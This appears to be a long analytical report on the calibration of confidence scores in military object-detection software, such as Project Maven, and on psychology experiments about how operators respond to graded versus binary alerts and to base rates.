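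A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. In the example, 685 of the 1,000 boxes are correct. A detector that gave every box a score of 0.685 would have an ECE of zero, and an operator could not use its scores to choose between boxes.

The bins can also hide large errors. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, uses 25 bins, so scores of 0.98 and 0.999 fall into the same one. In the earlier example with 2% targets, 0.98 meant even odds and 0.999 near certainty, and a test with 25 bins can't show whether the software separates the two properly. Narrower bins would, but they need many more labelled images. If a bin holds 20 boxes and 16 are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

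Detectors need a modified measure of calibration error. A classifier labels every image it receives, so engineers can count all its correct and incorrect answers. A detector also leaves empty places unmarked, and these correct rejections can't be counted. Engineers therefore compare the detector's confidence score with its precision, the share of its boxes that mark real objects of the stated class. This measure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), ignores missed objects. If a detector marks ten objects as launchers, each with a score of 0.90, and nine are correct, its D-ECE is zero even if it missed ninety other launchers.

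The result also depends on what counts as correct. *Query2Uncertainty* adds a location-aware version, in which a well-placed box counts for more than a poorly placed one. For example, ten boxes might have an average score of 0.80, with eight marking real vehicles at an average location quality of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The D-ECE is zero, because eight of the ten boxes are correct. The location-aware error is 20 points, the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 (8 × 0.75 / 10). D-ECE matters more to a soldier who wants to know what an object is, while the location-aware error matters more to someone who will send its coordinates to an artillery battery.

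Averaging calibration over the whole image also hides differences between its parts. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes heat maps that show calibration for each part of the image, and reports that calibration is generally worse at the edges than in the middle. A box at the edge of a drone's view can therefore be less trustworthy than a box with the same score at the centre.

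### Temperature scaling

The most common repair is temperature scaling. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it produces one unrestricted number for each class, called a logit. The software turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Temperature scaling changes $T$ and leaves the rest of the network alone. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes it as dividing the trained network's output by one positive constant.

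Engineers find the constant using labelled images that the network did not train on. They run the network on these images, try different values of $T$, and keep the one that makes the true labels most probable overall. If the network was overconfident, that value is above 1.

Suppose the logits for a vehicle are 4 for truck, 2 for launcher and 0 for tank. With $T = 1$, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. With $T = 2$, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same because every logit is divided by the same positive number. The network therefore chooses the same label, and its accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

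If the software gives each object a single target score, temperature scaling also preserves the order of the objects, so a crew that checks the highest scores first will check them in the same order as before. With three or more classes, scaling can change the order of objects ranked by top probability. A vehicle with logits of 2, 1 and −10 has a top probability of 73%, and one with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has 79%. At $T = 2$ these become 62% and 58%, so the first vehicle ranks higher.

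The repair can also change which objects appear on the screen. If the display hides anything scored below 70% and nobody adjusts that threshold, the truck in the example disappears when its score falls from 87% to 67%.

### Why neural networks became overconfident

The standard reference is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo and colleagues, 2017). It found that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, even though they made fewer classification errors. Calibration depended strongly on a network's size, and larger networks tended to be worse calibrated. It also depended strongly on normalization, a technique that makes large networks easier to train, and on regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data.

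They left explaining this to future work. A likely reason is that training rewards a network for raising the probability of the correct label even after the network picks that label. A large network can learn to label nearly all its training images correctly, and further training then pushes its scores on them towards 100%. Its scores on new images are also high, although it gets more of those wrong.

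In their tests, temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest remedy and often the most effective. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that later studies confirmed some of their other findings. An engineer should therefore suspect that a new network is overconfident, but only a test can show whether it is and by how much.

Object detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers, because a detector's confidence score depends partly on how well the box it draws fits the object, and because most of an image is background. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of software that finds people in infrared images, treats better detection and worse calibration as separate effects of a design choice. It also measures how much of the added calibration error can be removed by simply rescaling the scores. A buyer of thermal sights could therefore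 get a new version that finds more people but has less accurate scores. The paper cites Kuzucu and colleagues, who found that well-designed corrections applied after training can outperform methods that build calibration into training.

Much recent research on detectors uses images such as road scenes, cells under a microscope and printed pages. Measuring error on those images can't replace testing on radar or sonar data, where the noise and the objects are different.

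### What goes wrong in the field

Temperature scaling and the reliability diagram both use a sample of images, so their results apply only to similar images. A large 2019 comparison, cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that accuracy and calibration both get worse when the data change.

The best-known military example became public in December 2021, when Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, about an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its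 confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

In Simpson's account, the 90% was the program's own estimate, so the story is about calibration, though people sometimes retell it as if the Air Force believed the program was 90% accurate. If the average score was 0.90 and a quarter of the outputs were correct, the ECE was at least 0.65. But Simpson gave round figures in a talk, and the article does not say how many images the testers used or what counted as correct. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the test can't show which change caused the poor performance. It does show that a program can give very high scores while performing very poorly, and that an operator could not tell this from the scores alone.

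Temperature scaling fitted to the oblique images would probably not have helped, because the program performed well on those. Even a new temperature fitted to the overhead images might have failed, because the top probability can't fall below an equal share (50% with two classes, 10% with ten), however high $T$ is. A two-class program that is right a quarter of the time therefore can't be calibrated this way.

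Terrain and weather cause similar failures. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, told The Wire China that recognition software that worked in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the software failed to recognize objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Labeling a destroyed tank as a tank is correct, but a crew could still waste a missile on it. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

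Camouflage mainly causes misses. In a Military Times report carried by Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. D-ECE would not count these misses at all. Decoys cause false detections instead. An inflatable launcher can look just like the launchers in the training data, so the software is likely to give it a high score. That score is too high when the enemy has put many false launchers in the field.

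Objects outside the detector's list of classes lower the accuracy of every score. A detector that is perfectly calibrated on listed vehicles might draw 100 boxes with a score of 0.90. If ten of the boxes are on farm machines that the list leaves out, those ten are wrong and about 81 of the other 90 are right, so only about 81% of the boxes are correct instead of 90%.

### Remedies and what they assume

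The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) announced a method for training neural networks to be right when they report high confidence. The announcement gives no test results. Engineers have several general methods for the same purpose, but each depends on conditions that an enemy or a new theatre can remove.

In an ensemble of detectors, the software must first match the boxes from different networks that refer to the same object. Suppose three of five networks mark a vehicle with a score of 0.90 and the other two don't detect it. If the software averages the scores and counts the missing boxes as zero, the combined score is 0.54. Another published rule keeps only the most confident box, which would give 0.90 and hide the disagreement. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*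 (2026) explains that a combined score should reflect how much the networks agree, so that a box that only a few of them support doesn't get high confidence.

An ensemble relies on its networks making different mistakes. Five networks all trained on oblique images may make the same mistake on an image of a missile taken from above, and their combined score would then be as misleading as any single network's score.

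A rejection rule withholds the label when an object looks too unlike the training data. The developer can use familiar images to set the rule so that it wrongly rejects, say, 5% of them. But no setting guarantees what share of unfamiliar objects it will catch, because that depends on objects nobody has tested. The rule also misses unfamiliar objects that resemble the training data. A farm machine might trigger it, but a good decoy would not, because it is built to look like an object the network was trained to recognize.

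Conformal prediction produces the prediction sets described earlier, such as "truck or launcher". Aaron Roth explained how to build them at the workshop that the National Academies summarised. The method works with any existing classifier. The engineer chooses a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits the model's output. One simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives that label. The engineer then calculates the score for the true label of every image in a separate labelled set, and finds the value that 95% of the scores fall below.

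If that value is 0.85, the software keeps every label for a new vehicle that has a nonconformity score below 0.85, which means a probability above 15%. For the half-hidden vehicle, with probabilities of 55% for truck, 40% for launcher and 5% for tank, it gives the set "truck or launcher". The probabilities need not be calibrated, because the labelled images set the cut-off.

The 95% guarantee holds only on average and only while new data resemble the old. To protect rarer cases, engineers can set a separate cut-off for each group, such as images taken at night or in snow. Roth noted that groups often overlap, as when an image shows a launcher in snow at night. He presented a newer algorithm that handles overlapping groups. Its error shrinks towards zero over time, even if the data shift unexpectedly.

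That result would be valuable in war, but the algorithm corrects itself by comparing its sets with the true labels, and a crew may never learn what a vehicle was if it drove away or burned. The guarantee also holds only over the long run, so the sets could be wrong too often in the first days of a campaign. No version can include the right answer if the object's class is missing from the list.

For a known change, such as a move from desert to forest, the most dependable remedy is probably to collect labelled images in the new place and test again. Manson says the Maven team did this in Ukraine, where software companies retrained their models on satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, began to recover, but the recovery took time, and an army needs its targeting software most in the first days of a war.

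### Published accuracy figures for Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, distinguishes Maven's target recognition software from the Maven Smart System. That platform combines the software's detections with other data and shows potential targets in yellow boxes. The published accuracy figures are for the recognition software.

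The earliest accuracy reports conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press report that Maven's software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says that early detections for special operators in Somalia were wrong more than half the time.

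The two claims could both be true, since they come from different places and may count different things. If a video shows 100 vehicles and the software draws 200 boxes, 80 of them correct, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its boxes are wrong. "Accuracy" without a definition could refer to either percentage.

The most quoted comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Kyiv Independent gives the same first two figures but says they are for identifying tanks, and that the 30% figure is for snow. Neither account gives the number of images, the rate of false detections or the time the analysts had.

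The software could still help analysts despite the 24-point gap. If analysts and the software made independent errors, at least one would be right in about 94% of cases. Kraus reports that during one US raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The software can also scan far more ground than any analyst, which Maven's developers gave as one reason a direct comparison was unfair. Manson says the developers had no measure of human accuracy at first, so they couldn't easily tell whether the software was better or worse.

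The figures also don't show whether Maven's confidence scores are calibrated, because the published accounts include no scores. Software that is right 60% of the time may be perfectly calibrated if its average score is 0.60. If its average score is 0.95, the scores greatly overstate its accuracy, which is a serious problem for an operator.

Later reports add little that a tester could use. CSIS says that the Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no detection accuracy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. It has also created formal evaluation criteria and a standard information card for models. When MeriTalk covered the process, the agency had accredited two models, one from its own Maven program and one from a partner in the intelligence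 community. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition on the autonomous drones she investigated "has not been successful". She also told The Wire China that software trained on many images of Chinese ships could recognize a destroyer in a demonstration but was still less accurate than anyone would want.

### A test without a reader

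A calibration test compares the software's confidence scores with the true labels, and an accuracy test compares its labels with the true ones. Neither test involves anyone reading a display, so a good result can't show that operators will use the number well. A bad result doesn't prove that operators will be misled, since they may learn to correct for a score that is always too high.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports that recalibrating a network that forecast rain cut its ECE from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 and left its accuracy at about 80%, but people who used the forecasts reported no more trust in the recalibrated version than in the original. Similarly, only an experiment with people can show whether a crew that sees 67% beside a truck instead of 87% would look longer, hold fire or ignore the change.

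## Laboratory experiments on graded and binary alerts

Psychologists have compared graded and binary alerts since the 1980s, usually by testing students at desktop computers. They simulate the detector, so they know how often each level of alert is right, and they record which alerts people answer or skip.

### Two tasks at once

An alert is most useful to someone who is busy with something else, so the usual experiment gives each participant two tasks. One needs steady attention, such as a tracking task in which the participant uses a joystick to hold a drifting cursor inside a box. The other is to watch for events such as engine faults or approaching aircraft, with the help of an imperfect alert. Participants must divide their attention between the tasks, and some designs enforce this by showing only one task at a time. In the simulated drone mission of *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics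 in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), participants could open either the tracking display or the threat detection display, but not both.

Researchers can easily measure compliance by counting the alerts that people answer and timing the answers. Reliance is harder to measure because it consists of doing nothing when there is no alert. Wickens and Colcombe inferred it from delays. A pilot who took a long time to notice a conflict that the software had missed had probably been relying on the software to detect conflicts. Errors in the tracking task show how much attention the alert took up or freed.

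Researchers proposed graded alerts as a remedy for the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people may not count an amber light as an error when there is no problem, because it means only that there may be one. And if people respond to strong alerts and skip weak ones, they should have more time for other work.

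### Answering strong alerts and skipping weak ones

The idea of graded alerts goes back to Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, who tested it in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers and judging whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition. Software reported the likelihood of a signal at four levels, using a coloured light or a synthetic voice. Two of the levels were degrees of confidence that there was no signal. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alerts can improve how people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. But only four people took part, and according to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alert improved monitoring only when tracking was hard and did not improve the tracking itself.

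*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) describes a larger and clearer test. Thirty students did tracking and resource-management tasks on one screen. When an alarm went off, they could turn to a second screen, at a right angle to the first, and check the state of two engines. Each half-hour session had 18 real engine faults. The binary alarm went off 100 times, so its PPV was 18%. The graded alarm also went off 100 times, but 16 of its signals were marked "danger", of which 14 were real, and 84 were marked "warning", of which 4 were real. The students knew these proportions in advance.

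With the binary alarm, true and false alarms looked and sounded the same, and participants checked 56% of the true ones and 54% of the false ones. With the graded alarm, they checked 80% of the true alarms and 27% of the false ones. The increase in checks of true alarms was larger when participants' other tasks were demanding.

Students also earned and lost points for their choices. Leaving aside the time a check took, checking an alarm raised the expected score if the alarm had more than a one-in-seven chance of being real. A score-maximizing student would therefore have checked every binary alarm, but the students skipped nearly half of them and missed about 8 of the 18 faults. With the graded alarm they missed about 4, the number a score-maximizing student would have missed by ignoring every "warning".

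Wickens and Colcombe found no average gain in speed or accuracy from using three alert levels instead of two. In each of their two experiments, 12 student pilots did a tracking task while watching for traffic conflicts. In the first, tracking error was about 7% higher with the three-level alert, mostly when it was a coloured border rather than a voice. In the second, the three-level alert made pilots less accurate when tracking was hard, and the coloured version also slowed them down.

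A possible reason, based on their event counts, is that the pilots had an extra colour to interpret, but red alerts were hardly more likely to be right than binary ones. In the first experiment, 81% of red alerts marked real conflicts, compared with 78% of binary alerts. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. Amber alerts were right about half the time, so they gave pilots little reason either to look or to carry on tracking. Wiczorek and Manzey raise a related objection, that the display graded the distance between aircraft and not the likelihood of a conflict.

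### Real targets among the weak warnings

People who skip weak warnings also miss the real targets among them. This did little harm in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, because only 4 of the 18 faults came with a weak warning. A series of experiments in Berlin shows the effect when weak warnings include more of the real targets.

In the 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, 60 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals by working out the difference between two numbers and typing it in, while an alarm system checked a new container of the product every eight seconds. The participant could click "repair" for each container. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The binary alarm went off 68 times, with a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that were correct) of 43%. The graded system gave 16 red alarms with a PPV of 88% and 52 amber warnings with a PPV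 of 29%.

Half the participants could not check a container themselves. Among them, those with the binary alarm answered about 70% of alarms, while those with the graded system answered 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings. Those with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions in total, completed more orders and reported more trust in the system.

Wiczorek and Manzey counted misses and unnecessary repairs together, and their discussion credits the graded system with reducing both. Their response rates imply that the whole improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and that misses may have risen slightly. Without access to other evidence, participants could not tell a real fault from a false alarm within an alert level, so they must have skipped the two at about the same rate. About 15 of the 30 faults fell at the amber level, and skipping 69% of them means missing about 10.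 Adding the fault that triggered no alert gives 11 or 12 misses with the graded system, compared with about 10 for the binary alarm. Unnecessary repairs fell from about 27 to 13 or 14.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk repeated the comparison with 44 students and added a four-level system. The students could not check the containers. The table gives the average response to each level.

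| Alert | Times given per 100 containers | Real faults among them | Times answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three levels: red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Three levels: yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four levels: red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Four levels: amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Four levels: yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

Wrong decisions fell with each added level. This time the researchers counted the two types of error separately. Both graded systems led to fewer unnecessary repairs, but there was no significant difference in misses. The researchers describe misses as the more safety-relevant error, and in air defence a miss may mean that an incoming missile gets through.

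The scoring probably encouraged these misses. Participants lost two points for either a missed fault or an unnecessary repair, so responding to an alert improved their expected score only if the alert was more than 50% likely to be real. Under this scoring, they were right to skip the yellow warnings, and they would have been right to ignore every binary alarm too, since the PPV of those alarms was 43%. The experiment can't show whether people would still skip a warning with a 29% chance of being real if a miss could kill them.

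### The number of levels

The students with four levels answered most amber warnings and almost no yellow ones. They may have treated the four levels as two, in which case a binary alert with a higher threshold would have served them just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* with 60 students in the same simulated plant. They compared the three earlier systems with a strict binary alarm, which had a PPV of 69% and went off only where the four-level system would have shown amber or red.

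The strict alarm did best. The students who used it had the fewest misses, although it gave no alert for about 7 of the 30 faults, more than any other system. These students all had the same number of misses and unnecessary repairs, which suggests that they simply followed the alarm. The four-level system did better than the ordinary binary alarm on overall sensitivity, but the three-level system was not significantly better than the binary alarm. Ten of the 14 students who used the four-level system ignored most yellow warnings, and half of them treated amber like red.

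When penalties were equal, the extra levels offered little benefit. A perfect player would make about 18 errors per 100 containers with the strict alarm, the three-level system or the four-level system. Students using the strict alarm reached that figure because it gave them no reason to hesitate, while those using graded systems lost points by responding to some weak warnings and ignoring others.

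The result would change if a miss counted as much as ten unnecessary repairs. Someone who obeys the strict alarm makes 11 unnecessary repairs and 7 misses, equivalent to 81 unnecessary repairs. Someone who answers every alert from any of the other systems makes 39 unnecessary repairs and 1 miss, equivalent to 49. But that person would have to tolerate many false alarms, and people who skipped as many alerts as the Berlin students did would still do better with the strict alarm. Zirk and colleagues also doubt that developers will build an alarm prone to misses when they could be held responsible for those misses, and they suggest four levels as a compromise.

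More than four levels seem to add no benefit. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) compared three, four and five levels with 48 participants. Four and five levels both led to more correct decisions than three, but did not differ significantly from each other. Zirk and colleagues also describe a 1991 experiment in which Shurtleff asked people to identify polygons as friends or foes. Alerts with four and eight levels worked better than a binary one, but Shurtleff found no differences among four, six and eight levels.

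### When operators can check for themselves

Weapon crews usually have evidence besides the alert, such as the camera image. Half of the participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment could click a button to see a picture that showed whether a container was faulty. Of these participants, those with the binary alarm checked 92% of alarms and accepted 1% without checking. Those with the graded system checked 92% of the amber warnings but accepted 63% of the red alarms without checking.

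Among participants who could check, the graded and binary groups made equally few wrong decisions, far fewer than participants who couldn't check. Graded alerts still saved time here, since their users completed more orders. Checking reduced the number of orders only in the binary group.

This advantage depended on a check that was quick and conclusive. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (2015), ran two more experiments and found no benefit of graded over binary alarms when they made checking more demanding. This is surprising, since an operator gains more by skipping a demanding check than an easy one. Wiczorek and Manzey also discuss an earlier experiment by Bustamante in which checking still left at least 12% uncertainty and graded alarms gave no benefit. Checking a thermal image of a distant vehicle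 is more like the check in Bustamante's experiment than like checking the picture in the Berlin experiment.

In the newest comparison, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students at Tsinghua University searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which were in 30% of the bags. The software marked a suspected item with a red rectangle and gave either a binary message ("danger" or "safe") or a four-level one ("danger", "warning", "possible safe" or "safe"). The students could always see the raw image. Each student used both kinds of message with software that was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of cases.

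At 70% and 80%, the students' performance did not differ significantly between graded and binary messages. At 90%, they did worse with the graded messages. Their sensitivity was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the software alone, so they would have done better by following it. With the binary messages, they beat the software by about 11%. Zhou suggests that when the software is nearly always right, finer gradations lose their value and the additional messages cause confusion.

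The analysis included only 18 students, six at each reliability level, so one or two confused participants could have produced this drop. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the software, which is awkward because the experiment was partly meant to test whether people do worse than the software.

Zhou's message counts and the earlier experiments together suggest when graded alerts help. The table shows how much more believable the top alert level was than the binary alert it replaced.

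| Experiment | PPV of binary alert | PPV of top level | Effect of graded alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bustamante and Bliss | 18% | 88% | More true alarms checked, fewer false ones |
| Wiczorek and Manzey, no checking | 43% | 88% | Fewer wrong decisions |
| Zhou, 70% reliability | 50% | 69% | No significant difference |
| Zhou, 80% reliability | 63% | 77% | No significant difference |
| Zhou, 90% reliability | 79% | 89% | Lower sensitivity |
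| Wickens and Colcombe, first experiment | 78% | 81% | Same accuracy, worse tracking |
| Wickens and Colcombe, second experiment | 72% | 71% | Less accurate when tracking was hard |

Grading helped when the binary alert was usually false and the top level was usually true. It had no effect, or did some harm, when people already had good reason to believe the binary alert. The experiments differ in many other ways, and Zirk and colleagues found no significant gain from three levels with the same PPVs that Wiczorek and Manzey used, so this pattern is plausible but may not always hold. If it does, graded alerts should be most useful where real targets are rare, because even a good detector's binary alerts are mostly false there.

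### A simulated drone mission

At MIT, Xi Jessie Yang and Julie Shah set up the dual-task experiment closest to a military job. Each participant played a soldier who had to keep four drones level while looking for threats in photographs the drones sent back, with help from either a binary or a graded alarm (Robohub, *Building better trust between humans and machines*, 2016).

The resulting paper, *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017), tracked participants' trust throughout repeated use instead of asking about it once at the end. It reported that more informative alarms may reduce the cry-wolf effect. This agrees with the higher trust ratings in Berlin, but neither result shows that people trusted the right alerts. In the Robohub article, Shah says that increasing trust "is not the right goal" and that people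 need help to calibrate it.

Wiczorek and Manzey's trust ratings also show how hard such scores are to interpret. When participants could check containers, trust in the binary alarm rose slightly over the session and trust in the graded system fell, although the graded system was more useful. The researchers attribute this to users of the graded system mostly checking amber warnings, so that most of what they saw for themselves was the system being wrong.

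### Changing the format of the cue

A display can show a degree of confidence as a number, a word or a bar. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether the choice of format matters. Participants' only task was to judge whether images of random dots contained more blue or orange dots, either alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time.

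The aid always gave a verdict, "blue" or "orange", along with a measure of how strong its evidence was. In two of the experiments this measure was a raw value, either a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third it was a verbal expression of confidence, with or without a visual one. Performance was similar in every format and far below the ideal. It matched some of the least efficient strategies that Bartlett and McCarley had modelled. In their earlier work, the least efficient strategies included tossing a coin whenever the person and the aid disagreed.

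These experiments compared different ways of showing confidence. Three others in Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, compared graded cues with binary ones, again with a 93% reliable aid, and performance was similar there too. The aid improved people's judgments with either type of cue, but showing its confidence did not improve them further.

In theory, a graded cue should have helped participants, because it shows when to follow the aid and when to rely on their own eyes, but they apparently didn't use it that way. Participants in the dual-task experiments face a simpler decision, whether to leave the tracking task. They can respond to red alerts and skip yellow ones without weighing the alert against any evidence of their own. This may be why graded alerts have done better at directing attention than at improving judgments about an image the person is already looking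 at.

### Students and weapon crews

People answered believable alerts more often than doubtful ones in both Berlin and Virginia, in quite different tasks, and there is no obvious reason soldiers would respond differently. The exact response rates are much less likely to carry over. Answering an alert in most of these experiments was much more like turning a camera towards a contact than firing at one, because it meant looking at a gauge or clicking "repair", and in Zirk and colleagues' version an error cost a student five euro cents.

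Events were also far more frequent than in most military work. In Berlin, a container arrived roughly every six to ten seconds and 30% were faulty. About half of the aircraft in Wickens and Colcombe's displays were on a conflict course. Bustamante and Bliss made faults rarer, but there were still 18 in half an hour, or one every 100 seconds. Researchers need high rates to collect enough responses in an hour or two. A radar crew might see no real attack for months, and may then skip even strong alerts, or answer every alert because they have little else to do.

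The students also knew more about their alarms than a crew could. In the later Berlin experiments, they practised on 100 containers, heard a sound after every mistake and then saw the true PPVs. A crew that moves to a new theatre has no such figures, and it may never learn whether a vehicle it ignored was a launcher. Training could make up for some of this, but it could also make crews less flexible than the students if drills require the same response to every alert.

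In the Berlin experiment, participants who could check containers accepted most red alarms without looking. This did little harm because 88% of those alarms were real, but the same habit would be dangerous in a crew. Decoys or an unfamiliar viewing angle could lower the share of real alarms to 25%, the accuracy of the US Air Force's experimental program. The crew would then check amber warnings carefully while accepting red alarms that were mostly false.

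## Laboratory experiments on base rates and predictive value

A detector's hit rate is the chance of an alert when a launcher is present. The operator needs to know the chance that a launcher is present when there is an alert, which was only 27% for the launcher detector in the sparse sector. An operator who reads in a manual that a detector has a 90% hit rate might confuse the two and think a flagged vehicle has a 90% chance of being a launcher.

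Base rate neglect is the tendency to give base rates too little weight. Experts do it too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that physicians sometimes give a medical test's hit rate when asked for its PPV.

People usually give the base rate some weight. In an experiment with abstract probability problems, *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) found that 12% of answers agreed with Bayes' rule, 5% ignored the base rate completely, and 25% fell between the two. Another 57% fell outside that range, so neglect alone can't explain most of the errors. On average, people gave the base rate about 45% of its proper weight. If an operator gave the launchers' base rate the same weight (equivalent to raising the odds of 1 to 49 to the power 0.45), an alert with a PPV of 27% would seem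 to have a PPV of 76%.

### Learning the PPV from experience

An operator who has seen many alerts knows from experience how often they are right (their positive predictive value, or PPV) and doesn't need Bayes' rule to work it out. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Participants earned bonuses for accurate tracking and for fast responses. They responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate PPVs, responses were either quick or slow, with few at moderate speeds. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that most responses were quick at PPVs of 39% and above, and slow at 25%.

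Getty and colleagues considered these strategies close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties they had set, so a slow response doesn't prove that someone has misjudged an alarm. At a PPV of 25%, three out of four interruptions are for false alarms.

Wiczorek and Manzey asked whether people's estimates of the positive predictive value (PPV) predict their compliance with alarms. They divided 56 students into five groups and gave each group chemical plant alarms with a different PPV (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). After a practice round, the students estimated how many alarms had been right. Their estimates followed the true values but were less extreme, too high at 10% and too low at 70% and 90%.

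The estimated PPV correlated at 0.65 with the share of alarms that students later answered. Trust ratings correlated at only 0.35 with that share and did not account for the link between estimated PPV and compliance. The true PPV also differed between groups, so the 0.65 doesn't show that two people with the same alarm would behave differently if they estimated its PPV differently. Trust was lowest in the 50% group, not the 10% group. The students may have been rating how predictable the alarm was, since an alarm that is wrong nine times in ten is fairly predictable.

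Manzey and colleagues looked at individual behaviour in what appears to be the same set of 56 students. On average, compliance at the lower PPVs looked like probability matching, such as answering about 30% of alarms when 30% are real. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. At a PPV of 30%, answering 30% of alarms at random is right 58% of the time, while ignoring them all is right 70% of the time.

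The students used very different strategies, which the average does not show. Of the 35 students whose alarms had PPVs of 50% or less, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. An average for a whole air defence unit could similarly fail to show that one operator ignores every alert and another obeys every one.

In a second experiment, another 80 students could check each container, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Almost nobody ignored alarms any more. Even at a PPV of 10%, students checked nearly all of them, and they made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% at a PPV of 70%, because they were less likely to trust an alarm without checking it. But checking took time, and at PPVs of 50% or less, students completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time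 for a check had little effect on how often students checked, but adding another task changed it.

The students accepted a 10% risk of an unnecessary repair but not a 10% risk of a missed fault, although both errors carried the same point penalty. Günzler and Manzey describe the same pattern in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*. People seem to tolerate a little uncertainty when they follow an alarm but not when they contradict it. This habit is useful when following the alarm means turning a camera, but when it means firing, a crew with the same habit might accept a one-in-ten chance of hitting the wrong object without a further look.

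### Which figure to display

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested whether it matters which figure operators see. Sixty university students did a tracking task and searched photographs for threats in a simulated drone mission much like the one Yang and Shah built at MIT. A threat was present in 30% of the ten-second trials. Each student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one.

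One group saw the detector's overall accuracy. Another saw its predictive values, meaning the PPV and the share of non-alerts that were correct. The third saw the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of non-targets that trigger no alert. Students practised calculating their group's figures until they got them right, and the figures stayed on the screen throughout. The researchers didn't tell them the base rate.

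| | Overall accuracy | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker detector: figures shown** | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Trust (0 to 100) | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| Compliance | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Reliance | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Total score (out of 15) | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| **Stronger detector: figures shown** | 90% | 78% and 97% | 93% and 89% |
| Trust (0 to 100) | 77 | 72 | 70 |
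| Compliance | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Reliance | 80% | 91% | 60% |
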